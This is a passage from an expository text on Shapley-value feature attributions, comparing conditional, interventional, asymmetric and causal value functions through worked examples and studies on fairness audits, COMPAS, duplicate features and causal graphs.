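Sundararajan and Najmi give small examples of such failures. In one, the model is f = y², and a second feature x is unused. Almost all of the data are split equally between (1,1) and (1,2), and a tiny fraction are at (5,5), the input to explain. The model's output there is 25, and its average output is close to 2.5. No other point has a 5 for either feature, so knowing one feature is enough to identify the input and bring v to 25. The conditional method therefore splits the gap of about 22.5 equally and gives the unused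 feature about 11.25.

They use the same data to argue that conditional attributions are not linear. y gets the full 22.5 when they explain y² as a function of y alone, and nothing when they explain f = x as a function of x alone. If the attributions were linear, y would get 22.5 for the sum, y² + x. But the gap for the sum is 26.5, and each feature gets 13.25.

This example changes the list of features along with the model. If the list includes both features each time, y's attribution is 11.25 for the model y² and 2 for the model x, which add up to 13.25. A conditional average of a sum is always the sum of the conditional averages, so conditional attributions are linear as long as the data and the list of features stay the same. The example does show that adding an unused feature to the list changes the attributions of the others. Sundararajan and Najmi also found large departures from linearity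 in an ensemble of two shallow decision trees. Trees that small cannot use all ten of the available features, so a change in the list may explain that result too.

Their monotonicity example is harder to dismiss. The model is f = 100x + y, and the data consist of (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) in equal numbers. The average output is 67.3. For the input (1,0), the conditional attribution of y is

½ × ( [100 − 67.3] + [100 − 100.5] ) = 16.1

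and for the input (1,1) it is

½ × ( [51 − 67.3] + [101 − 100.5] ) = −7.9

Raising y from 0 to 1 raises the model's output by 1 but lowers the conditional attribution of y by 24. This happens because y is 0 in the data only when x is 1, which adds 100 to the output. A reader of the conditional attributions could easily conclude that raising y lowers the output. The interventional attribution of y rises by exactly 1, from −0.67 to 0.33.

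To see whether such effects arise in practice, Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients from ten features. They used lasso regression, which tends to set coefficients to 0. The resulting model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. For a sample of 20 patients, the conditional method gave nonzero attributions to the unused features, while the single-reference method gave them 0.

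Sundararajan and Najmi's experiment shows that unused features can get credit on ordinary data, but it is unclear how much of this credit came from correlation. They computed v by averaging over patients with exactly the same values, so a patient with a unique blood measurement matches only herself, as the input (5,5) does in their small example. The attributions changed when they also counted patients with similar values as matches.

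Sundararajan and Najmi are particularly concerned about fairness audits. If a model obeys a rule against using a certain feature, conditional attributions may still make it appear to have broken the rule.

### Why some auditors want unused features to get credit

Some fairness researchers want the credit that Sundararajan and Najmi object to. A lender can remove race from a model's inputs and still treat racial groups differently, because other inputs may reveal race. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives examples of a single feature that can reveal a protected trait (names on a résumé) and a combination of features that can do so (browsing history). *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features linked to the trait, from complex proxies, which are linked to it only as a set. According to that paper, lenders' quantitative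 reviews check for variables that are highly correlated with a legally protected trait, and institutions often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. These lists can miss complex proxies because they classify each variable separately.

An interventional attribution cannot reveal either kind of proxy by giving credit to race, because the attribution of race is 0 if the model never receives it, even if a postcode identifies race perfectly. With the conditional method, an auditor can list race as an extra feature, and race gets credit if knowing it changes the expected output. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) quotes Jethani and colleagues, who say that conditional values reflect the model's dependence on the information in a feature "rather than its algebraic dependence". *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature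 importance measures* describes the disagreement over giving credit to a feature the model does not use. It links the conditional method to work by Adler and colleagues on the indirect influence of features, which can help to diagnose redlining, the use of neighbourhoods as a stand-in for race. Merrick and Taly, by contrast, regard credit for a feature with no effect on the output as paradoxical.

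Chen and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a linear model that predicts whether a person will die within five years from their age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They used data from 25,535 people surveyed between 1999 and 2014 in the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). The model did not use body mass index (BMI), so BMI's interventional attribution was 0. When they included BMI in the conditional calculation, it received credit because it is correlated with features the model does use, presumably waist circumference most of all. The other features became relatively less important.

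They conclude that conditional values could help detect a model that depends implicitly on an excluded sensitive feature. They also note that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can identify surrogate variables.

*Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2021) applied the idea to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Race was not one of its inputs. The researchers had no access to the tool, only to its predictions for 5,278 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida. They counted a score in the upper six of ten bands as a prediction of 1 and the rest as 0. They considered five features: race, gender, age, number of prior convictions and whether the current charge was a felony.

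Their method, cohort Shapley, is a form of conditional value computed only from real cases. For each set S, v(S) is the average prediction among the defendants who match the person on the features in S. Race had a positive attribution for every Black defendant and a negative one for every White defendant, averaging 0.067 and −0.101 respectively. For Black defendants, the average attributions of all five features add up to 0.098, the amount by which their average prediction exceeded the overall average. Race therefore accounts for about two thirds of that difference, although COMPAS did not use race as an input.

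Mase, Owen and Seiler drew no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair. They warn that a variable missing from their data could change the size or even the sign of the effects. In *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022), they acknowledge that giving credit to variables outside the model is controversial, but they consider it desirable for a method to be able to do so.

### Does the credit show reliance or only correlation?

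When a model uses a single feature and the data list one unused trait beside it, the conditional attribution of the trait has a simple form. Once the used feature is known, the trait adds nothing. The trait's attribution is therefore

½ × (average output for people with that trait value − average output for everyone)

In the schooling example, this is half of 0.8. An auditor could compute the difference between the averages directly, without Shapley values. *FairLint-DL* (2026), a tool for checking the fairness of neural networks, reports that race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010 on a standard income data set, yet the ratio of favourable prediction rates between racial groups was 0.564, where 1 would mean equal rates. The paper takes this as a sign that race affected the predictions through correlated features. The comparison between groups revealed the problem without any conditional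 values.

The conditional attribution depends on the model. If a model gives everyone the same score, no feature gets any credit, however strongly the features are correlated. An unused trait gets credit only if the model uses something that carries information about the trait. In this weak sense, the credit shows that the model relies on a proxy.

But the credit also depends on the population. If the lender uses the same income score in a town where schooling and income are uncorrelated, the attribution of schooling drops from 0.4 to 0. In a town where their correlation is −0.8, it becomes −0.4. The attribution also doesn't show whether a lender chose income because it predicts repayment or because it tracks a protected trait, since two lenders with the same formula and the same applicants get the same v and the same attributions.

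Even slight dependence between features can give conditional credit to a feature the model does not use. Mase and colleagues' 2022 paper includes an example with three binary features and the model f = x₁ − 2x₂, which does not use x₃. If all eight combinations are equally common, the features are independent and the attribution of x₃ is 0. If the combination (1,1,0) cannot occur and the other seven are equally common, the conditional attribution of x₃ for the input (0,0,0) is 2/63, or about 0.03. An auditor who treated every nonzero value as evidence of a proxy would therefore raise many false alarms.

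In the COMPAS study, Mase and colleagues repeated the calculation with the recorded outcome, whether the defendant actually reoffended, in place of the prediction. Race still received average attributions of 0.032 for Black defendants and −0.048 for White defendants, about half the size of those for the predictions. Such credit can therefore arise from the data alone, without a prediction model, and a tool that predicted the recorded outcomes perfectly would have the same attributions. The difference between the two sets of attributions is more informative about the tool. Relative to the recorded outcomes, learning that a defendant was Black was associated with predictions too high by an average of 0.035, and learning that a defendant was White with predictions too low by an average of 0.054. Even that difference could come from inputs to COMPAS that are missing from the data.

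#### When zero credit hides a dependence

An attribution of 0 for a protected trait does not rule out a dependence between the trait and the model's score either. In an example from *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023), a feature X₁ takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 with equal probability, and the protected trait is its square, which is 1 or 4. The model uses only X₁. Both groups have an average score of 0, so the conditional attribution of the trait is 0 for everyone, even though the score reveals the trait completely.

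The groups can fare very differently under such a model. If a lender uses X₁ as the score and approves everyone above 1.5, it approves half of the people with a trait of 4 and nobody with a trait of 1. The conditional value function compares average outputs, so it does not distinguish groups that differ only in the spread of their scores. Explaining the approval decision, coded as 1 or 0, instead of the score fixes this here. The trait then gets 0.125 for people with a trait of 4 and −0.125 for people with a trait of 1.

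Mougan and colleagues instead train a second model, which they call an Equal Treatment Inspector, to guess a person's group from the attributions of the features other than the protected trait. If this model does better than chance, those features contribute differently to the predictions for the two groups. They prove that if the attributions are independent of the trait, the predictions are too.

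The reverse is not true, as their example shows. One group has high values of the first feature and low values of the second, and the other group has the opposite pattern. A model that adds the two features gives both groups the same distribution of scores, so a comparison of predictions would miss the difference. But the linear formula gives the first feature an average interventional attribution of 2 in one group and −2 in the other, which the inspector can detect. So proxy detection does not require a method that credits unused features. However, the inspector cannot establish that the model relies on its inputs in a forbidden way. In a linear model, interventional attributions are rescaled inputs, so the inspector will succeed whenever the inputs that the model uses reveal the group, including inputs that the lender has good reason to use.

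#### Which features to hold fixed

Someone has to decide which features are legitimate before legitimate dependence can be separated from illegitimate dependence. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a ranking that is correlated with gender only because gender is correlated with education, which is relevant to the task. Its test for hidden bias removes the parts of the ranking and the protected trait that the relevant features can predict, then measures the association between what remains. If people with the same relevant features still tend to be ranked differently by gender, those features cannot explain the difference.

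A conditional value function contains similar information. If L is the set of legitimate features, then v(L with gender) − v(L) is how much knowing gender changes the expected output when those features are already known. Gender's Shapley value averages this difference over every subset of the other features. An auditor who can justify one choice of L would learn more from the single difference than from the average.

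*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same separation for a variable's effect on predictive accuracy. It measures how much a variable helps on its own, how much it helps once all the others are known, and the Shapley average over all sets of other variables. It calls the first two "marginal" and "conditional" importance, but these terms are unrelated to the interventional and conditional value functions. A variable that is merely correlated with the signal can help on its own but add nothing once the others are known. The Shapley average divides credit for shared information among all the variables that carry it.

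*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) uses a chain of three variables to show how much credit redundant variables can receive. Each of the first two variables determines the next, apart from some noise, and only the third affects the outcome directly. Once the third is known, the other two add no information about the outcome. Yet when the Shapley formula divides the explained variance of 3, the variables get 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, so the two redundant ones receive more than a third of the total. Zheng and Raskutti replace the average over orders with the minimum, which gives both redundant variables 0. This shows whether a variable is needed, but it may not suit an auditor looking for proxies, since a trait that the inputs fully reveal would also get 0.

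#### Retraining the model

An auditor may also want to know which of several correlated inputs acts as the proxy, and the answer can change when a lender retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. If two inputs are nearly interchangeable, one model may rely on income and its retrained version on the debt-to-income ratio, with equally good predictions, so a ranking that is correct for each model has to change. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public data sets, and they claim that switching to conditional values does not help when the features have equal causal effects.

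The two-feature formula supports this claim in a simple case. For the input (1,1), the conditional attributions differ by (1 − ρ)(β₁ − β₂). With a correlation of 0.8, a model with coefficients (1, 0) gives attributions of 0.6 and 0.4, and one with coefficients (0, 1) gives 0.4 and 0.6. The conditional method shrinks the difference between the features from 1 to 0.2, but the feature that the model uses still gets more credit.

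Caraker and colleagues go further and call SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination provably unreliable under such correlation. Their argument supports this claim for audits that rank the correlated inputs against each other, but it is less clear that the argument applies to the credit assigned to an excluded trait. If the trait is equally correlated with both inputs, it receives the same attribution under both models in the example for the input (1,1).

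### What happens when a feature has a copy?

Listing an unused feature changes the conditional attributions of the other features, and an exact copy is the most extreme case. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* works out the general formulas. Suppose the model is f = A × B, where A and B are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the input is (1,1). The average output is 0.25. With one feature known, v is 0.5, and with both known it is 1. Each feature gets

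½ × (0.25 + 0.5) = 0.375

Now add a third feature C to the list that always equals B. Once either B or C is known, the other adds nothing. A comes before both of them in one third of the orders and after at least one of them in the remaining two thirds, so

attribution of A = ⅓ × 0.25 + ⅔ × 0.5 = 0.417

attribution of B = attribution of C = ⅓ × 0.25 + ⅙ × 0.5 = 0.167

B and C together get 0.333. The copy adds no information and doesn't change the predictions, but it shifts credit from the information in B to A.

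The interventional method has a different problem with copies. The credit it gives each one depends on how the model's formula uses them. The table compares models that give the same output on every real input, where C always equals B.

| Model | Features listed | Interventional: A | Interventional: B and C together | Conditional: A | Conditional: B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A × B | A, B | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
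| A × B | A, B, C | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.417 | 0.333 |
| A × B × C | A, B, C | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.333 |

If the model does not use C, the interventional attributions do not change, and C gets 0. If the model also multiplies by C, these attributions change because the calculation includes cases where B is 1 and C is 0, although no such case exists. The conditional attributions are the same for both formulas but depend on whether C is on the list.

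The choice of which features to list can thus determine the result of a fairness audit. Suppose B is a sensitive trait and C is a harmless-looking feature that matches it perfectly. An audit that lists A and B gives the trait 0.375, while an audit of the same predictions that also lists C gives it 0.167. With B and eight copies on the list, the trait would get only 0.031. Someone could therefore make a sensitive trait look unimportant by adding near copies of it to the list, without changing the model.

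Adding a copy of a feature can lower or raise the combined credit of the feature and its copy. In the product A × B, each feature contributes more when the other is known. Adding a copy of B therefore raises A's credit, because B or its copy is more often already known when A is added. If the model is instead "A or B", either feature alone is enough for an output of 1. Each feature gets 0.125 without a copy. With C as a copy of B, A gets 0.083 and B and C together get 0.167.

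Researchers who design markets for data have studied this gain because sellers could exploit it. In *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), two sellers offer the same feature, and the Shapley value pays each of them half. If one seller lists the feature twice, the shares become two thirds and one third. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that the Shapley value is vulnerable to such copying in games where each addition is worth less the more the buyer already has. The first copy brings the largest gain. Paying each seller only what the buyer would lose without that seller's data removes the incentive to copy, but two sellers of the same feature would then both receive nothing.

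*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) does the opposite, crediting each feature with its largest contribution to any set. For the product A × B, this gives A, B and C 0.5 each, and adding the copy doesn't change the other features' credit. Zheng and Raskutti's minimum would give B and its copy 0 each. Neither rule produces attributions that add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. Shapley values have that property but lack stability under copying.

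An auditor who wants to keep it as well can treat B and C as a single feature, which restores 0.375 for A and 0.375 for the pair. This is easy for exact copies, but for features that are only correlated, such as waist circumference and BMI or postcode and race, she has to decide how strong a correlation justifies combining them.

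## Which of the two answers a causal question?

The conditional method credits schooling because someone who learns an applicant's schooling can make a better guess at her income. That doesn't mean more schooling would raise her income or her score. These are separate questions in causal theory, which researchers brought into the dispute over the right value function in 2019.

### Seeing and setting

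Suppose half of the days in a seaside town are hot. Somebody drowns on 10 percent of the hot days and 2 percent of the cool ones, and ice cream sells well on 90 percent of the hot days and 10 percent of the cool ones. If sales are high today, the day is hot with probability 0.9, so the chance of a drowning is

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%

If the town hands out free ice cream every day, people eat a lot of it in all weathers, and the chance is only

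0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%

The weather is a confounder, a common cause that makes ice cream sales and drownings rise together although neither affects the other. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) use the same example to point out that a model's prediction can change with ice cream sales even though the sales don't cause drownings.

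The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to mark the difference. E[Y | X = x] is the average outcome among cases where someone sees that X equals x, and E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average outcome after someone sets X to x. With Z for the weather,

E[Y | X = x] = sum over z of E[Y | x, z] × P(z | x)

E[Y | do(X = x)] = sum over z of E[Y | x, z] × P(z)

The two answers differ only in their weights. High ice cream sales are evidence of a hot day, but giving ice cream away doesn't make the day hotter. In a causal graph, where arrows run from causes to effects, setting a variable deletes every arrow that points into it.

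The conditional and interventional value functions differ in the same way.

### The argument from the program's inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, turned this resemblance into an argument for the interventional function. It has four steps:

1. A person's real features are one thing, and the numbers that a program receives are another. They normally match, because someone copies the features into the program. But a clerk could type in a different income without changing anyone's pay.
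2. The numbers cause the output. This holds whatever causes what among the real features, since the program reads nothing else.
3. Typing in fixed values for the inputs in S cuts the link between those inputs and the person. The other inputs still come from real people, so they keep their usual joint distribution, including any dependence among themselves.
4. The average output after the intervention is therefore the average of f with the inputs in S fixed and the rest drawn from that distribution:

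E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The right-hand side is the interventional value function. Computing it does not require a causal graph of the world, because the argument uses causal knowledge only in its second step.

Janzing and colleagues concluded that Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the wrong expectation and then approximated it with the right one. They wrote partly to stop other researchers, such as Aas and colleagues, from "improving" the software by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately. They claim little originality. They say Datta and colleagues' 2016 paper contains all of their ideas at least implicitly, but predates SHAP and so could not discuss it. One difference is that step 3 preferably samples whole rows of the data, whereas Datta and colleagues shuffle the columns.

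The argument is hard to fault as an account of the program, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must be asking a different question.

### What the argument does not give

An applicant earns $4,000 a month and pays $2,000 of it on her debts, so her debt-to-income ratio is 50 percent. The lender's model reads both income and the ratio. A raise to $5,000 would lower the ratio to 40 percent, and both changes may help her score. The interventional value function fixes the income input and takes the ratio from other applicants, so the attribution to income leaves out any effect the raise has through the ratio.

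*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) distinguishes between direct and indirect effects. A feature's direct effect is the change in the model's output when that feature changes and the distribution of the other features stays the same. Its indirect effect is the change that comes from other features responding to it. Interventional attributions contain only direct effects, so if income causes several other features, much of its influence can be attributed to them instead.

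Janzing and colleagues and Heskes and colleagues both write the value function as E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], but they mean different things by it. Janzing and colleagues apply the do-operator to the program's inputs, so the left-out features do not respond. Heskes and colleagues apply it to the features in the world, so the left-out features respond wherever the causal graph has an arrow. Heskes and colleagues called their values "causal" because "interventional" was already in use for explanations of the program. Not every paper follows this usage, so a reader who meets "interventional" should check whether the left-out features respond to the intervention.

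### Methods that use a causal graph

Heskes and colleagues' causal Shapley values keep the usual average over all orders and change only the value function:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], with the intervention in the world

If the graph has no hidden common causes, the calculation goes through the features in order from causes to effects. It keeps each known feature at the applicant's value and draws each unknown feature from its distribution given its direct causes, whether those are known or already drawn. v(S) is the average of the model's output over many such draws. Knowing a feature's value shifts the draws of its effects but not of its causes, whereas the conditional value function shifts both.

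Most users do not have a full causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues ask them only to sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and state for each group whether a hidden common cause or mutual influence links its members. Setting one member of a group shifts the others under mutual influence but not under a common cause.

If all the features form one group, the attributions are the interventional ones when the features share a hidden common cause, and the conditional ones when the features influence one another.

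In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) keep the conditional value function but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. For example, if the features are age, schooling and income, and we know only that schooling affects income, three of the six possible orders remain. A cause then gets credit for everything it reveals about its effects, and an effect gets credit only for what it adds. This gives up the symmetry axiom and keeps the other three. Frye and colleagues think symmetry is too strict, because if one feature completely determines another, a user may want to credit the cause alone.

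Frye and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Their only causal assumption was that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Averaged over the data, sex had a fairly small conditional attribution but the largest asymmetric one. The asymmetric attribution was roughly 3 percent of the model's accuracy, which they consider significant because 76 percent of people fall into one of the two classes anyway. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and under the restricted orders it gets the credit for that information. Putting effects first would measure how much sex adds once all of those are known. An auditor could defend either order, and the two would probably give her very different impressions of the model.

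The do-Shapley values of Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, drop the model altogether:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

Here Y is the outcome in the world, such as whether the applicant repays, not the lender's prediction. Jung and colleagues give the example of Alice, a customer who is likely to cancel a video streaming service. The company wants to know how much its discounts, sales calls and advertising each contributed to her decision. It can't learn this from a model's attributions if the model has learned only correlations. Jung and colleagues derive their values from axioms for causal contributions and give a criterion for estimating the values without an experiment.

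### A chain worked through

The lender whose score is the applicant's income is a good test case. Let X₁ be schooling and X₂ be income, with a correlation of 0.8. Suppose that schooling raises income, so the graph is X₁ → X₂, and that the applicant is one standard deviation above the mean on both. As before, the interventional method gives schooling 0 and income 1. The conditional method, for which v(schooling) is 0.8, gives schooling 0.4 and income 0.6.

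With the causal function, giving her this schooling also raises her expected income to 0.8, so v(schooling) is 0.8 and the attributions are again 0.4 and 0.6.

The asymmetric method allows only the order that starts with schooling, which gives schooling 0.8 and income the remaining 0.2.

Whether conditional and causal values agree depends on the direction of the arrow. Heskes and colleagues compared four graphs that produce the same data. The table shows the results of applying their formulas to the applicant, with the attribution for schooling first and income second.

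| Source of the correlation | Interventional | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling affects income | 0 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Income affects schooling | 0 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Hidden common cause | 0 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 and 1 |
| Each affects the other | 0 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.6 |

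The interventional and conditional columns never change, because neither method uses the graph. If family background causes both schooling and income, the conditional method still gives schooling 0.4, although more schooling would not raise this applicant's income or her score. The asymmetric method makes the same mistake because it cannot distinguish a hidden common cause from mutual influence. Conditional values therefore match the causal ones only for some causal graphs, and we cannot tell from the data whether the true graph is one of them.

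In the chain, where asymmetric and causal values disagree, Heskes and colleagues think the choice may depend on context. They cite evidence that people tend to blame the root cause when events follow one another in time, which favours the asymmetric version. But asymmetric values can change abruptly without good reason. For example, a model might take two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. For an output of 1, each feature gets an attribution of ¼. If the user declares that the first feature precedes the second, the asymmetric attributions become 0 and ½, even if the first has no causal effect on the second, while the causal attributions stay at ¼.

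#### Two days at the same temperature

Heskes and colleagues' main example with real data is a model that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from the date, two variables for the season, and four for the weather. They assumed that the season affects the weather and compared two days in 2012. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for October 10, when the temperature was 13 degrees Celsius, and 6,241 for December 3, when it was 13.27 degrees.

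The interventional attributions for season and temperature were almost the same on both days, and temperature got nearly all the credit. The asymmetric method put most of the weight on season. The causal method credited both, and its explanations for the two days differed. Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal method's explanations because 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December, and people judge an event against what is normal in the circumstances.

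That is a reason to think people would like causal explanations, but it is not evidence that the interventional ones were wrong about the model, which received nearly the same temperature on both days. Heskes and colleagues did not ask users which explanation they found more helpful, and they write that user studies should do so.

### Do conditional values assume that correlation is causation?

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, criticizes the conditional method more harshly. The argument starts from an identity for two features. The conditional attributions equal the mean of two sets of asymmetric attributions, one calculated with an arrow from the first feature to the second and the other with the arrow reversed. In the table above, the two arrows give 0.8 and 0.2, then 0 and 1, and the mean is 0.4 and 0.6.

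Rozenfeld interprets this as a hidden assumption in the conditional method that whenever two features are correlated, each causes the other. The interventional method ignores the unknown links between features and keeps only the link that is certain, from the inputs to the prediction. He therefore considers the conditional method unsound and recommends the interventional one. He regards the interventional method's weakness, that it runs the model on unusual combinations of inputs, as a practical problem.

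The identity is correct, but it doesn't establish this conclusion by itself. A Shapley value for two features is always the mean over two orders, whatever the value function, so the interventional attributions can be decomposed in the same way. The identity also depends on using the asymmetric method, which Rozenfeld calls causal. With Heskes and colleagues' causal values, averaging over the two arrows gives 0.2 and 0.8, which differs from the conditional result.

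His criticism does apply to anyone who reads the 0.8 in v(schooling) as an effect of schooling. An auditor who reads it as a prediction, to find out what they can infer about the score from schooling, isn't making a causal claim.

### When the outcome causes the features

In all the examples so far, the features come before the outcome. With medical tests the order is often reversed, because a disease causes the readings. Martin and Haufe (2026) show in *cc-Shapley* that conditional attributions can then mislead even with two features.

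A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In the simulated data, 15 percent of patients have diabetes, and

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0. The average carbohydrate intake is 60. From Martin and Haufe's formula, a glucose reading of 133 after an average breakfast means a chance of diabetes of about one half. After a breakfast with 100 units of carbohydrate, the same reading means a chance below 1 percent, because the food accounts for it. After a breakfast with 20 units, the chance is above 99 percent.

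A large breakfast therefore gets a negative conditional attribution, even though breakfast and diabetes are independent in these data. They become related only once the glucose reading, which both of them affect, is known. A variable with two causes is called a collider, and the false association that comes from observing one is collider bias. A reader could easily take the negative attribution to mean that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

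Martin and Haufe's remedy is to see the feature under study but set the others. For each set S of other features, they calculate

E[Y | X_i = x_i, do(X_S = x_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

and average the results with the usual Shapley weights. They call the result cc-Shapley, for "causal context". Carbohydrates now get 0. On their own they carry no information about diabetes, and if someone sets the glucose level by hand, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so it can't connect the two. Glucose still gets credit, and knowing the breakfast makes it more informative. The price is that the attributions no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

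Martin and Haufe also ran the other causal methods on this example. The do-Shapley values were 0 for both features, which is correct because neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes, but is of no use for diagnosis. Asymmetric values, adapted to explain the outcome, gave the expected result here but treated intermediate variables inconsistently in other graphs. Causal Shapley values gave carbohydrates a negative attribution, which Martin and Haufe count as an error.

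Whether the negative attribution is a mistake depends on what it is supposed to explain. A good model correctly lowers its estimate when the breakfast entered is larger and the glucose reading is the same. The negative attribution therefore describes the model accurately and is misleading only if read as a claim about what causes diabetes.

Three further tests support the same conclusion. In a second simulated example, the features were body mass index (BMI), blood glucose and long-term blood sugar, and a high BMI raised the risk of diabetes. The conditional method gave a high BMI a negative attribution, while cc-Shapley gave it a positive one.

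Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each and studied how a second feature changed the importance of the first. When the second feature acted mostly as a collider, observing it changed the first feature's regression coefficient, but setting it did not.

The only real data came from measurements of eight proteins whose causal graph is known. For one of them, PKC, the conditional attributions were mixed or even negative, while the cc-Shapley attributions kept the slight positive association that PKC has with the target on its own. The theory predicts this result, but one data set with no independent record of each protein's importance is weak evidence that the method would help scientists in practice.

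### Genes and tumour stage

A cancer study shows how much a single causal assumption can matter. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) used data on 845 people with colorectal cancer to predict how long each would live without a relapse. Their model combined gene data with tumour stage, age, sex and the site of the tumour. They measured accuracy with the C-index, roughly the share of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5, and their best model scored 0.754 on patients it had not seen.

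The model scored 0.754 with all the features and 0.731 without the gene data. This small drop can understate the importance of genes, because genes can influence the stage that a tumour reaches, so the model keeps much of their information through the stage. Van de Wiel and colleagues therefore used Shapley values, with a conditional value function for accuracy, to divide the score of 0.754 among the features.

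| Method | Guessing | Genes | Tumour stage | Age, sex and site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 0.500 | 0.130 | 0.091 | 0.033 |
| Genes before stage | 0.500 | 0.173 | 0.062 | 0.019 |

The genes' share of the improvement over guessing rises from about half to about two thirds. The model and its predictions are the same in both rows, so the increase comes from the assumption that genes affect stage. That assumption is biologically plausible, but the higher figure is not evidence for it.

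Van de Wiel and colleagues chose asymmetric over causal Shapley values because the causal version requires knowing whether genes are correlated with age, sex and tumour site through mutual influence, a hidden common cause or both, and clinical researchers often can't tell. They warn readers not to interpret asymmetric values causally without further assumptions. The attributions respect a causal order but still measure information. If a hidden factor drives both the genes and the stage, the genes receive credit for the information they carry about the stage, even though changing the genes would not affect it.

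### Who knows the graph?

The usual objection to all of these methods is that hardly anyone knows the causal graph. Frye and colleagues acknowledge that data sets often have hundreds or thousands of features and that a full causal model of them is exceedingly rare. Janzing and colleagues avoid the problem by asking only about the program. For questions about the world, researchers have offered several replies.

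A partial causal order of the features may be enough. For example, age and sex come before education, even if the rest of the order is uncertain. The software package *shapr* (2025) calculates both asymmetric and causal Shapley values from such an order. For causal values, the user also has to declare whether hidden common causes link the features within each group. In the schooling example, this declaration determines whether schooling gets 0 or 0.4, and the user can't correct a wrong choice from the data.

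Another reply is to estimate the graph. For their 3,000 random systems, Martin and Haufe used an algorithm that recovers the graph's arrows from the data alone. The algorithm requires linear relationships and non-normal noise, and they generated their data to meet these conditions. For other data, they write, finding a valid graph is difficult and often takes expert knowledge. Frye and colleagues note that such algorithms vary widely in performance.

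Even a known graph may not be enough, since hidden common causes can make it impossible to calculate an intervention's effect without an experiment. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes a known graph with unknown equations, and it allows hidden common causes as long as v(S) can still be calculated for every S. With twenty features, there are about a million sets to check. According to *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), checking each feature on its own is enough, which takes twenty checks. This makes the calculation more practical, but the graph must still be known.

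*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* treated the need for causal knowledge as a drawback, but Rozenfeld argues that a method without a causal graph just replaces explicit assumptions with implicit ones. Heskes and colleagues' one-group results support him when the question is about the world, because reading interventional attributions as effects of real changes assumes that hidden common causes explain every correlation. Reading them as effects of entering different numbers into the model doesn't require that assumption.

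Cheng and colleagues ask how much a user can learn about the world from the program alone. They change one input of a model while holding all the others fixed, and average the change in the prediction over the data. They prove that this average differs from 0 exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, under four conditions:

- the data include every relevant variable
- the statistical dependencies in the data match the causal graph
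- the model has learned the outcome's probabilities exactly
- none of the features is an effect of the outcome

The user needs to know only that the outcome causes none of the features. For twenty features, that means knowing twenty facts instead of the roughly two hundred in a complete causal order. Biologists, for instance, may know that genes affect a protein without knowing how the genes affect one another.

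The conditions are strict, and both simple examples above break one. If a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales without the weather, its predictions change with sales because sales stand in for the missing cause. Cheng and colleagues accept such a stand-in as a useful substitute, but banning ice cream wouldn't prevent any drownings. In the diabetes example, glucose is an effect of the outcome, so breakfast changes the model's prediction although it doesn't cause the disease.

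## What happens when the model is queried on inputs that could not occur?

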